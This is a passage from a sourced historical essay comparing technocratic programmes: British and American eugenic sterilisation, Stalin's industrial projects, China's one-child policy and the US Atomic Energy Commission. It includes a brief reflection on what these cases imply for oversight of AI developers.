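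Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP from the pottery family, led the resistance. He distrusted almost all state compulsion, including national insurance. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he warned the Commons against "the growing authority of specialists in the legislation of the country", because ordinary people had no grounds to dispute a doctor's diagnosis. He also noticed a conflict of interest. The officer who reported on whether an inmate was fit to leave would work for a home that lost income whenever an inmate left.

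According to Mulvey (2007), in *Individualist Thought and Radicalism*, Wedgwood lost a vote to postpone the bill, 242 to 19. The government dropped it anyway, partly because of his group's obstruction and the bill's eugenic overtones, but more because of the cost of the new bureaucracy. When the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, reintroduced the bill the next year, he credited Wedgwood and another Liberal, Frederick Booth, with important changes. McKenna had removed his own power to add new categories and any reference to "the Eugenic idea" (Hansard, 1913). Wedgwood later reminded the House that the government had also removed the duty to keep what he called a black list (Hansard, 1914).

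But the bill still allowed the authorities to detain a feeble-minded woman for bearing an illegitimate child while on poor relief, so removing the word left much of the eugenic purpose in place. Mulvey says the changes cut the number of people affected from perhaps 150,000 to 20,000 or 30,000. This probably overstates Wedgwood's success, because McKenna told the House that the lower figure covered the people the authorities would deal with at first, who were no more than a third of the eventual total.

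The second reading passed by 368 votes to 11, and Hansard (1913) gives that margin as the reason only three avowed opponents were put on the committee. In July Wedgwood spent two nights proposing dozens of amendments on his own, but the bill passed its third reading by 180 to 3. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey saw the Act as a case of "government for the people by experts" rather than government by the people. The Act confined people partly to stop them having children, so Hansen and King are too generous when they write that Britain adopted no eugenic policies at all.

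### The defeat of sterilisation in Britain

In July 1931 Major Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked leave to introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation that he had prepared with the Eugenics Society. Sterilising anyone for non-medical reasons was then illegal, even at the patient's request, according to The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill*. Lawyers usually traced the ban to the common-law rule that people cannot consent to their own maiming. The rule helped opponents of sterilisation, who only had to stop bills from passing. But it cannot explain why Britain and America differed, because the American states had inherited much the same common law and their legislatures overrode it.

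As a safeguard, Church proposed that the patient, a relative or guardian, the national Board of Control and a judicial authority would all have to agree. But he also admitted that he considered the bill "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilisation of the unfit. He may have thought this would reassure people who wanted more, but it also confirmed his opponents' fears.

In Hansard's record of the debate, another Labour member, the physician Hyacinth Morgan, replied that the apparent rise in mental deficiency came from better diagnosis, that economic conditions caused much of it, and that a child or a person without adequate reason could not give real consent. He called the bill pagan, anti-Christian and "anti-working class", and pointed out that no expert had proposed sterilising Europe's royal families, who carried haemophilia. He predicted that eugenicists would gradually raise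 the standard of fitness so that the law covered more and more citizens. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89.

The Catholic Church and the labour movement had different reasons to oppose the bill. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in an encyclical seven months earlier, and many working-class people suspected the Eugenics Society, whose members were overwhelmingly upper class, of waging a concealed class war. Christians and socialists were both divided. The Evening Post's *Mental Defective* (1931) reported that the Anglican bishop of Birmingham, Ernest Barnes, supported the bill. Ellen Wilkinson, a prominent figure on the Labour left, voted for it, as did the Conservative Anthony Eden, while the Labour leaders George Lansbury and Arthur Henderson voted against it.

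The eugenicists then turned to civil servants, with more success. In 1932 the Ministry of Health appointed a committee on sterilisation under Laurence Brock, a senior official who had arranged the inquiry and regularly supported the Eugenics Society. Another member, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, belonged to the Society's own committee for legalising sterilisation. After holding 36 meetings and hearing 60 witnesses, the committee unanimously recommended voluntary sterilisation. Hansard (1934) records a motion asking the government to act on the report, and Hansard's *Voluntary Sterilisation* records another attempt by campaigners in 1937.

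No bill followed, although the Brock committee's report strongly favoured the campaigners' case. The health minister, Hilton Young, told campaigners that he found the proposals desirable, but that the report had left "the old opposition unshaken". He refused to act because he was afraid of the voters. He worried about religious opponents and about a public that, to the eugenicists' dismay, thought of sterilisation as cutting people up.

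### Explaining the difference

Hansen and King conclude that eugenic ideas became law where ambitious politicians could gain from them. Johnson could build a career on restricting immigration, but a British health minister who took up sterilisation would have angered Catholics and the labour movement for little reward. One of the two main parties opposed sterilisation, and the Conservatives could not risk losing their own working-class voters. Catholics were a small share of the British population, but their alliance with labour gave them disproportionate influence.

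The number of formal checks on government does not predict which country passed sterilisation laws. Britain had a strong executive and no bill of rights, so a determined government could have passed one quite easily. The United States had a divided Congress, powerful courts and 48 state legislatures. British eugenicists had only one legislature to try, but the state legislatures probably helped their American counterparts, because a bill that failed in one state could succeed in the next, and drafters could copy wording that had survived in court.

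The comparison is imperfect. Hansen and King compare British sterilisation policy with American immigration policy because American sterilisation laws came from the states, while a British one would have been national. Their evidence about Johnson therefore does little to explain why legislators in Virginia or California voted for sterilisation. British eugenicists worried about the slums, whereas American eugenicists worried most about immigrants and race, and would-be immigrants abroad could not vote. Since 1913, Britain had also been able to detain the people it would have sterilised, which may have made sterilisation seem less urgent.

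The comparison supports the limited conclusion that a doctrine backed by eminent scientists, official committees and a good part of Parliament can still fail if organised voters oppose it. It is less clear whether the labour movement or the Church mattered more, since they acted together. Inmates in Britain were no better represented than Carrie Buck was in Virginia, but they had allies with votes, some of whom feared that they might be next.

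### Scientific criticism

A genetic objection to sterilisation predated Buck's case. Many eugenicists supposed that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness, so a child would be affected only if both parents passed on the harmful version. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful. If people marry at random, a fraction *q*² of them are affected, and a fraction 2*q*(1 − *q*) carry one harmful copy without being affected. If no affected person has children, *q* falls to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation.

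Church told the Commons that there were 300,000 certifiable defectives, about 0.75 per cent of the population of England and Wales. This makes *q* about 0.087, and about 16 per cent of people would be healthy carriers. Sterilising every affected person would reduce the number to about 254,000 in the next generation if the population stayed the same size. Halving it would take about five generations, whereas Church had hoped to make the problem manageable in "a generation or so". Brock's committee believed that carriers in the slums tended to marry one another, which would speed up the decline somewhat, but sterilisation would not prevent any cases with environmental causes.

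The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917, but it did not stop the Virginia law or Brock's committee. Scientists did more damage to the movement when they could influence its funding. In 1935 a review panel convened by the Carnegie Institution concluded that the Eugenics Record Office's work lacked scientific merit, and the institution closed the office at the end of 1939. The New York Times' *When racism was a science* also attributes the closure to growing public discomfort with Nazism. Withdrawing Carnegie's money, which had helped to build the office, was enough to close it, but by then the sterilisation laws no longer depended on the office.

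### Skinner v. Oklahoma

The U.S. Supreme Court had a second chance to reject compulsory sterilisation in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma's law of 1935 allowed the sterilisation of anyone with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had been convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. His jury had to decide only whether the operation would harm his general health, and nobody had to show that his criminality was hereditary.

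The justices ruled for Skinner, but on narrow grounds. Justice William Douglas called procreation one of the basic civil rights, but rested his opinion on the law's exemption for embezzlers. A thief who took more than $20 from a till three times might face sterilisation, while a clerk who embezzled the same amount would not. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the exemption irrelevant, since a state could begin with whichever class of criminals it liked. He thought the law invalid because it gave Skinner no hearing on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable, which science had not established for any class of criminals. Justice Robert Jackson accepted both grounds and added that a majority's power to conduct "biological experiments" on a minority had limits.

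None of them overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Stone cited it with approval and wrote that science had found some types of mental deficiency to be inheritable. The Oklahoma decision protected habitual criminals in that state and probably discouraged similar laws elsewhere, but it did nothing for inmates of institutions like Buck's. The Court had accepted the scientific criticism about crime but left alone the laws under which most sterilizations took place.

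### Churches and knowledge of Nazi practice

Religious opposition worked much better in Britain than in the United States, even though the United States had far more Catholics. Butler, the only dissenter in Buck's case, was the only Catholic on the Court. Doctrine alone was evidently not enough. British Catholics had allies in a national party whose supporters saw sterilisation as a threat to themselves, and American Catholics had no such allies.

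In Germany, no opposition of this kind survived. The Nazi sterilisation law, for which American laws had served as a template, took effect on January 1, 1934. It provided for hearings before special health courts, but these protected people no better than Virginia's procedures had. Historians usually estimate that the regime sterilised about 400,000 people, several times the American total, in little more than a decade. It also murdered psychiatric patients. This fits James C. Scott's view that high modernism is most destructive under an authoritarian state with a broken civil society. The American record fits his theory less well. Elected legislatures and independent courts kept the programme smaller but let it run for seventy years, perhaps because institutionalised people had almost no part in an otherwise healthy civil society.

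The dates don't support the common assumption that the Nazi example discredited eugenics everywhere. The Commons rejected Church's bill before Hitler took power, and British eugenicists at first cited the German law favourably. Revulsion at Nazi practice probably helped to defeat the Brock proposals later in the decade. In the United States, the Nazi example embarrassed the movement's leaders but did not end the sterilisations. Laughlin was among those embarrassed, having accepted an honorary degree from Heidelberg for his work on "racial cleansing".

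### Why sterilisation outlasted the theory

Most research on eugenics had assumed that sterilisation gradually ended after the Second World War, according to a review comment on Hansen and King's *Sterilized by the State*. Hansen and King show that the superintendents of institutions for the feeble-minded, and the campaigners who supported them, changed their arguments for sterilisation after 1945 to avoid being associated with Nazism. Eugenic arguments and committed eugenicists later influenced American policy on population, welfare and birth control.

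The new case was not hard to make, because the argument for sterilisation had never depended on heredity alone. Brock's committee had already said that mentally defective people could not provide a good environment for children, which would be a reason for sterilising them even if every child were born healthy. Holmes had mentioned a practical benefit for superintendents, who could discharge sterilised inmates and free places for others. Refuting the hereditary theory did not relieve crowded institutions or address legislators' worries about the cost of welfare.

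The law also made it easier to continue sterilisations in the United States than to stop them. The state laws and *Buck v. Bell* still stood, so a superintendent could continue without persuading anyone again. To stop him, a legislature or court had to act on behalf of people who had little money and few defenders, and whom the state had officially declared incompetent. North Carolina's programme continued for 38 years after the Eugenics Record Office closed. In Britain the law favoured opponents of sterilisation, which would stay illegal unless Parliament passed a bill.

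## Technical planning without opposition: Soviet industry and China's one-child policy

British ministers dropped sterilisation because they feared voters. Stalin around 1930 and Deng Xiaoping around 1980 had no voters to fear, and their Communist Parties also controlled the courts, newspapers and trade unions. Both governments wanted to catch up with richer countries quickly. The two cases differ most in the role of technical experts. Soviet politicians imposed their plans and shot some of the engineers who objected, whereas in China a missile scientist helped politicians justify the harshest plan proposed.

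### Gastev, Palchinsky and the first Five-Year Plan

Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker, trade unionist and poet, founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow in 1920 with Lenin's support. He took his method from the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed workers' movements to find the quickest way of doing each job. Gastev's staff filmed and photographed men swinging hammers, broke the swing into stages and drilled trainees in each one. In a 1919 essay he had also looked forward to a working class so standardised that letters and numbers could replace people's names. Other communists complained that he was turning workers into machine parts, which they could still do in print in the early 1920s. Stalin's police arrested Gastev in 1938 and shot him the following year.

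The first Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928, greatly increased the scale of Soviet industry. In *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993), the historian Loren Graham recounts its giant projects through the life of the engineer Peter Palchinsky. In a review for The Christian Science Monitor, Garfinkel (1993) writes that Stalin judged large projects by size alone, and that engineers who pointed out flaws risked prison or death as "wreckers".

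In 1901 the tsarist government sent Palchinsky to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling. He sent back tables and drawings showing miners living four families to a house with earthen floors, and when he tried to publish them, officials exiled him to Siberia. The Bolsheviks later jailed him, then used him as a consultant after a friend wrote to Lenin. He believed a project's success depended partly on the workers' training, the managers' motivation and the living conditions of workers' families. According to American Heritage's *Why The Soviet Union Died*, he also pressed the government to study each project's full human and economic costs, as well as the alternatives.

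The government mostly did neither. It built the world's largest steel mill at Magnitogorsk, which had no coal and no access by water, and the world's largest hydroelectric dam, on the Dnieper, in a region with plenty of coal. It used prisoners to dig the 227-kilometre White Sea Canal in about twenty months between 1931 and 1933, largely with picks and wheelbarrows. More than 100,000 worked there at the peak. Camp records list roughly 12,000 deaths, and some historians think the true number was at least twice that. The finished canal was too shallow for ocean-going ships.

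These projects meet all three parts of the test for subordinating welfare to technical progress. Stalin measured them by size, prisoners and conscripted peasants could not refuse, and Graham writes that Stalin considered the high death rate among relocated workers "an acceptable cost". Palchinsky saw the deaths as a sign of inefficiency as well as injustice.

Garfinkel, convinced by Graham's case, goes too far in calling later failures, such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident, inevitable. Palchinsky died two years before digging began on the canal, so Graham can only apply Palchinsky's principles to it in hindsight. Magnitogorsk was wasteful, but it supplied much of the steel for Soviet tanks in the Second World War, and German armies never reached it.

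### Engineers as critics and victims

The police arrested Palchinsky in 1928, and he was dead by the end of May 1929. Science Musings' *Martyred by technology run amok* says the authorities convicted him of treason without a trial. At a show trial in 1930, prosecutors named him as the leader of an "Industrial Party" of engineers plotting to restore capitalism. The police arrested thousands of other engineers in these years, and some of them designed the White Sea Canal as prisoners.

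So the people most committed to technical progress regardless of the consequences were politicians, and many of those who knew how to build things were their critics. Palchinsky was one of these critics, but he was also a technocrat, who considered workers' welfare part of engineering. Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III* quotes Graham as saying that Palchinsky wanted the engineer to become "an active economic and industrial planner", choosing where development should happen and in what form. Stalin, who had no technical training, borrowed the prestige of technology but disregarded workers' welfare.

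The engineers who survived learned to keep quiet. According to Garfinkel, Soviet engineers specialised extremely narrowly to keep their work out of public policy. On one visit Graham met a woman whose engineering degree was in "ball-bearings for paper mills". Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, had trained as a metallurgical engineer, and under him the state began another giant project, the Baikal-Amur Railway in Siberia. Putting engineers in power evidently did not bring back Palchinsky's questions. Forced labour shrank greatly after Stalin died in 1953, but the preference for giant projects lasted almost until the end of the Soviet Union.

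### Song Jian's model

Song Jian trained in Moscow and worked on missile guidance. His field was control theory, the mathematics of adjusting a system over time to reach a chosen goal. In 1975 he visited a technical university in Twente, in the Netherlands, where the young mathematician Geert Jan Olsder told him over a beer about research on population. Olsder recalled to Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that the problem was how to correct the age structure of an imaginary island without migration. Olsder's paper, quoted in Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, uses the birth rate to "steer" a population to a prescribed age profile as fast as possible. Song came across similar work at a congress in Helsinki in 1978 and set up a small team in Beijing.

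*China's one-child policy (1980)* (Bacaër, 2011) describes the team's model, which resembles one Western demographers already used. Let *P*(*k*) be the number of people aged *k* in a given year, and *m*(*k*) the share of them who die within the year. A year later there are *P*(*k*) × (1 − *m*(*k*)) people aged *k* + 1. Let *f* be the female share, which the team took to be 0.487, *b* the number of children an average woman has in her lifetime, and *h*(*k*) the share of those children she has at age *k*. People aged *k* produce *b* × *f* × *h*(*k*) × *P*(*k*) babies, and adding up the births across all ages gives the number of infants in the next year.

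Suppose that ten million people are aged 25 and that women have 12 per cent of their children at that age. This group has about 1.34 million babies in the year if *b* is 2.3, and about 584,000 if *b* is 1. Song's team took death rates and mothers' ages from sample surveys, started from the 1978 population, fixed a value of *b* and repeated the calculation for a hundred years. The projection took thousands of operations, and few people in China outside the military had a computer.

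| Children per woman | Forecast population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (Song's figure for 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 (Song's figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

Song's arithmetic was sound, but his inputs were unreliable. He put fertility in 1978 at 2.3 children per woman. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) puts it at 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, after a fall from nearly six around 1970. The most frightening forecast, 4.26 billion people, required fertility to stop falling and stay at three children per woman for a century.

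The model also assumed that the government could set *b* at will. Its equations left out what families wanted and what officials might do to them. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who wrote the main history of the policy's origins, told Marketplace (2010) that Song "treated people like missiles". Many rural families found having only one child unthinkable, partly because they relied on sons to support them in old age.

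Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of the world economy to predict collapse. The Seneca Effect's blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* objects that Song only extrapolated population trends. The blog is right about the mathematics, since Song's equations contain no food, land or income. Song could still have taken his sense of emergency from the Club of Rome, and Whyte and his co-authors also think he did.

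In February 1980 the leadership set a target of 1.2 billion people by 2000. In Song's own forecasts, the population never reaches 1.2 billion at an average of 1.5 children per couple, so the target did not require a one-child limit. Only his team's longer-term goal, a population of 700 million or less around 2080, required close to one child per couple. The team based that goal on its view of China's optimal population, which it could not derive from the model.

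### Why the gentler proposals lost

Social scientists had offered milder plans. In March 1979 the demographer Liu Zheng and two colleagues recommended that the state forbid third births and encourage couples to stop at one, without opposing a second. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer, proposed two children for everyone, with late marriage and a long gap between births. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) cites a 1985 calculation that Liang's plan could also have kept the population under 1.2 billion in 2000.

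In a Chinese-language essay, *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, Liang (2009) described how the missile scientists won. In 1978 Liu had admitted Song's colleague Li Guangyuan to a national population conference only as an observer, because engineers seemed out of place there. At the next conference, in Chengdu in December 1979, Li announced that a computer could print a hundred years of forecasts in under an hour. Liang watched him "conquer" the delegates, including a delighted senior official of the national birth-planning group. Researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University, who had also been working on computer forecasts, made far less impression at the conference. They had a less lively speaker and no ministry in Beijing behind them. Song's connections and salesmanship therefore probably mattered more than his mathematics.

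*Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) describes Song as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, a founder of China's missile programme whom Mao had trusted on science. Mao had suppressed much of Chinese social science but kept the weapons scientists at work, so in 1980 they had the computers and most of the prestige. As at Panama, success in one field gave them credibility in another. Qian recommended Song's paper to the head of birth planning, and the People's Daily published the results in March. The Central Committee announced the policy in an open letter on September 25, barely nine months after Chengdu.

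Liang nevertheless denies that Song was the policy's author. In February 1978 Hua Guofeng, then the premier, had promised to bring population growth below one per cent a year within three years. Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning, needed a way to do it, and her group adopted the formula "best one, at most two". Officials agreed in January 1979 to impose economic penalties for a second child. In December Chen dropped "at most two". Liang cites letters suggesting that she had paid no attention to Song's research before February 1980.

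Liang lost the argument to Song, so he has some reason to belittle him, but Liang's dates come from official documents and are hard to dismiss. They suggest that "hijacked", the word University of California Press uses for what the engineers did in its summary of Greenhalgh's book, is too strong. Olsder also thinks the policy would have come without Song. Politicians had probably nearly settled on one child before they heard of Song, and he gave them a scientific reason not to allow two. *Song Jian* (2011), published by the state-run China Daily, says that his theory helped the leadership formulate the policy.

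### The costs and the disputed number

The open letter was mild in tone. *One of the most troubling social policies of modern times* (The China Project, 2023) prints an excerpt in which the Central Committee asks party members to take the lead in responding to an "appeal", but local officials enforced the letter as an order. They had practice from the 1970s, when they limited most families to two or three children and in some places recorded women's menstrual cycles. In 1983, the worst year, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Liang writes that officials commonly took families' oxen, tore down their houses and marched people under escort to operations.

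The leaders wanted higher income per person, so the policy's purpose was nominally humane. But couples could not refuse it, and from the late 1980s an official who missed his birth targets could lose a promotion even if the local economy did well. Liang says that the central government criticised local officials for their rough methods but never corrected the one-child demand, which suggests that it was willing to accept the suffering to limit births.

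For several years the coercion did little even to lower fertility, which dropped in 1980, rebounded and then fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because couples had begun to marry younger. Over the longer run, parents who wanted a son aborted so many female foetuses that boys greatly outnumbered girls.

The government later claimed that it had prevented 400 million births. The figure came from an official study that drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and the actual births as 338 million births prevented. Officials rounded the number up as time passed, then moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the much larger fall in fertility before it. Whyte and his co-authors, who call the claim "entirely bogus", compared China with 16 countries that had similar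 birth rates in 1970. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births per thousand people without compulsory programmes, while the official study's projection for China was 28.

Goodkind replied that the critics had never made their own estimate. Using their 16 comparison countries, he calculated that birth planning since the early 1970s had made the population 520 million smaller by 2015, with 400 million of that due to the one-child programme. Using Vietnam as the comparison, the total was 360 million. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, answered that they had chosen the 16 countries to expose a weak method, not to model China. They also pointed out that Goodkind's own method, using Vietnam, gave only 257 million by 2005, far below the official claim for that year.

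Researchers dispute the policy's effect because they can't observe how fast fertility would have fallen without it as people grew richer. Goodkind argues persuasively that birth control since 1970 had a very large effect, but he is less persuasive about the one-child policy alone, because South Korea and Taiwan reached equally low fertility with voluntary programmes. Both were richer and more urban than China, though, so he may be right that coercion brought low fertility to China a decade or more early.

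### How the policy ended

Peasants forced the first relaxation of the one-child policy by hiding births, paying fines and quarrelling with local officials. In 1981 the party leadership responded by considering whether to let rural couples have two children, but provincial party secretaries and the birth-planning agency objected. The leadership settled in 1982 for a vague exemption for couples in "real difficulty", and in 1984 it told officials that this meant couples whose first child was a girl. Liang says that many local governments ignored the exemption, and that the whole country applied it only around 1992.

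In 1984, Liang persuaded Beijing to try a two-child policy in Yicheng county, according to Marketplace's profile of him (2010). Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, but the leadership did not extend the experiment.

By 2000 fertility was well below the level needed to replace the population, and the policy's founders had promised it would last only about thirty years. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing it out. The birth-planning commission, whose own future was in doubt, disputed the census and published the 400 million figure in 2006. In March 2013 the government merged the commission into the health ministry. It relaxed the policy that November and announced the end of the one-child limit in October 2015. By 2026 it was spending an estimated 180 billion yuan a year to encourage births,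 according to China Leadership Monitor.

Fear of an ageing population did more to end the one-child policy than the suffering it caused. Similarly, nobody below Stalin could stop a Soviet project, and change had to wait until he died. In China, evidence could reach the leadership, but it went through an agency whose budget and staff depended on the policy. The experts who had rightly favoured a two-child limit in 1979 waited 36 years for the government to adopt one.

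### Private companies in democracies

AI developers cannot conscript workers or shoot critics. Their engineers can resign and speak to the press, as some have. Their investors can withdraw, as investors in the Panama Canal did, whereas the Soviet White Sea Canal had no shareholders. James C. Scott's two political conditions for disaster, an authoritarian state and a helpless civil society, are mostly absent here. The Soviet case is therefore a poor guide to what a private company could do alone, but a better guide to what might happen if a government lent its powers to a developer.

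India shows how much elections can matter. Its government also pursued birth control aggressively in the 1970s, and after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, officials pressed or forced huge numbers of people into sterilisation. They recorded about eight million operations in the year to March 1977. Gandhi lost an election that month, and the number fell below one million the following year. Indian officials held beliefs about population similar to those of Chinese officials, but their campaign of mass compulsion lasted less than two years.

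Song's success is harder to dismiss as a product of dictatorship. He did not threaten anyone. China's leaders wanted a number, and he had a computer that his opponents lacked, so those who doubted his forecasts could not rerun them. Legislators today face a similar problem, because AI developers have unreleased models and computing power that few outside researchers can match. The problem is milder now because democracies let outsiders publish and rival companies often contradict one another, advantages that China's demographers could not count on. But if a government acts on a forecast within nine months, a rebuttal that takes two years will come too late, so it would help to give independent researchers the means to repeat the calculations before the government acts.

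## The US Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

Americans in the 1950s had elections and a free press, which Song Jian's critics lacked, but on nuclear questions they depended heavily on one source of information, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons, owned the main laboratories, paid for much of the research on radiation and could classify the results. From 1954 it also had to protect the public from the nuclear industry it was trying to create.

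### Three duties in one agency

Congress founded the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and gave the agency three duties: making and testing weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and guarding against its hazards. The country had no urgent need for more electricity. As Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, officials promoted nuclear power mainly because they feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union, and also because they wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

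A dispute in 1956 showed how the AEC weighed these duties. A group of utilities wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction anyway, three to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to give Michigan's governor the panel's report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

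The AEC answered to a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which usually complained that the agency regulated too much. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the two bodies as symbiotic. Congress nearly always followed the committee, so the AEC could not appeal to anyone else when the committee objected to a safety rule. In 1957 the AEC and the committee also removed a check that private insurers might have provided. Insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more, so Congress added $500 million in public coverage.

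### What the public heard about fallout

The AEC exploded about a hundred nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. In a 1957 booklet, it told people living nearby not to let reports of wildly clicking Geiger counters bother them. The AEC warned film manufacturers of coming tests because fallout had been spoiling their film. It gave no such warning to families whose children drank fresh milk, although radioactive iodine passes from grass to cows to milk and then collects in the thyroid gland.

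In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests had given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, with far higher doses for some children. (The rad measures absorbed radiation. For the kinds of radiation discussed here, one rad is about equal to one rem, the unit that measures biological effect.) A later calculation from these doses put the number of extra thyroid cancers at about 49,000, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000. Most thyroid cancer is curable, so far fewer people would die.

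Libby publicly defended the nuclear tests by arguing that the risk from fallout was small compared with the risk of weak defences. People downwind could not refuse the tests, and the AEC accepted some harm to them, so the case meets two of the criteria for subordinating welfare to technical progress. But the goal was military security, which a government can pursue without believing in technical progress.

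Outside scientists, who could measure fallout without a security clearance, made the AEC's assurances harder to sustain. In April 1953, radiochemistry students in Troy, New York, found their Geiger counters running high after a rainstorm brought down debris from a Nevada test more than 2,000 miles away. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected tens of thousands of baby teeth and reported in 1961 that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element that settles in bone, were rising.

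Scientific advisory bodies responded to the controversy by lowering their recommended exposure limits, and the AEC adopted the new figures from 1961. Workers could receive an average of 5 rem a year, about a third of the earlier limit. The limit for any member of the public was 0.5 rem, and the average across a large population could not exceed 0.17 rem. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. Public alarm about fallout and fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis both helped to bring about the treaty.

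### The radiation experiments

Secrecy lasted much longer where outsiders had nothing to measure. In January 1994, President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate government-funded experiments that had exposed people to radiation. According to the publisher's summary of *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996), the committee found nearly 4,000 such experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974. Most used tiny amounts of radioactive tracers, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

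Some of the other experiments were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them, to learn how fast the body excretes it. The wartime bomb project began the injections and the AEC inherited them. In the 1960s and early 1970s, AEC-funded researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington. The prisoners signed consent forms and were paid, but a prisoner's consent means less than that of someone free to leave. The committee also examined deliberate releases of radioactive material into the environment. In 1949, the AEC released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium works, partly to practise detecting Soviet plants from the air.

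A 1947 AEC memorandum ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to military secrecy. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation probably did less harm than the secrecy and the later failures "to deal honestly with the public". A congressional report had described many of the experiments in 1986, but few people noticed until 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified some of the plutonium patients, nearly all of whom were dead by then.

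### Project Plowshare

In June 1958 the AEC announced Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, cut roads through mountains and free natural gas from rock. NNSS's *Plowshare Program* (2023), a fact sheet from the Nevada test site, counts 27 tests with 35 explosions between December 1961 and May 1973. The biggest excavation test, Sedan, used a 104-kiloton device in July 1962 to throw out 12 million tons of earth, leaving a crater 330 feet deep and 1,280 feet across. According to HistoryNet, no other test in the United States produced more fallout.

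The most ambitious plan was a sea-level canal through Central America, the project that had ruined Lesseps. LLNL's *The Sedan Event (Project Plowshare)* says planners expected nuclear excavation to save a lot of time and money. They would have had to evacuate tens of thousands of people first. In 1970 a presidential commission on the canal concluded that nobody had shown nuclear excavation to be technically feasible or acceptable to other countries.

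Plowshare's promoters did measure success by how much earth they moved, but outsiders kept stopping them. The Inupiat of Point Hope, Alaska, opposed a plan to blast a harbour near their village, and biologists the AEC had hired warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou to people. The AEC shelved the plan in 1962. The 1963 treaty, as Physics Today recounts, banned any explosion that spread debris beyond a country's borders, which blasting a canal could hardly avoid. A crater test in 1968 released radioactivity beyond the test site, and no more crater tests followed. The gas experiments produced gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. In 1974 Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over any further nuclear explosions in their state.

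### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and chemist, directed research on radiation and health at Livermore, an AEC weapons laboratory. In 1969 his colleague Arthur Tamplin set out to rebut the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin estimated at most about 4,000 infant deaths, plus 8,000 deaths before birth. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, liked the rebuttal but urged Tamplin to move his own estimate to a more technical journal, which Tamplin refused to do.

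That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average of 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases annually, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They asked for a tenfold cut in the limit, and later for no releases at all. AEC officials replied that nuclear plants could not expose the whole population to that much radiation. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants running, planned or under construction would cause less than one extra case a year.

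These claims are more compatible than they sound. If about 200 million people each receive 0.17 rads, the total is 34 million person-rads, so 17,000 cases means one for every 2,000 person-rads. At that same rate, one case a year corresponds to an average dose of 0.00001 rads, a tiny fraction of the limit. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous a given dose was, but most of the gap between their figures came from the different doses they assumed. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the permitted average dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, and called the limit unnecessarily high. Walker calls the pair's estimates implausible, which is fair if they are treated as a forecast of what reactors would do, but too harsh if they are treated as a criticism of the limit.

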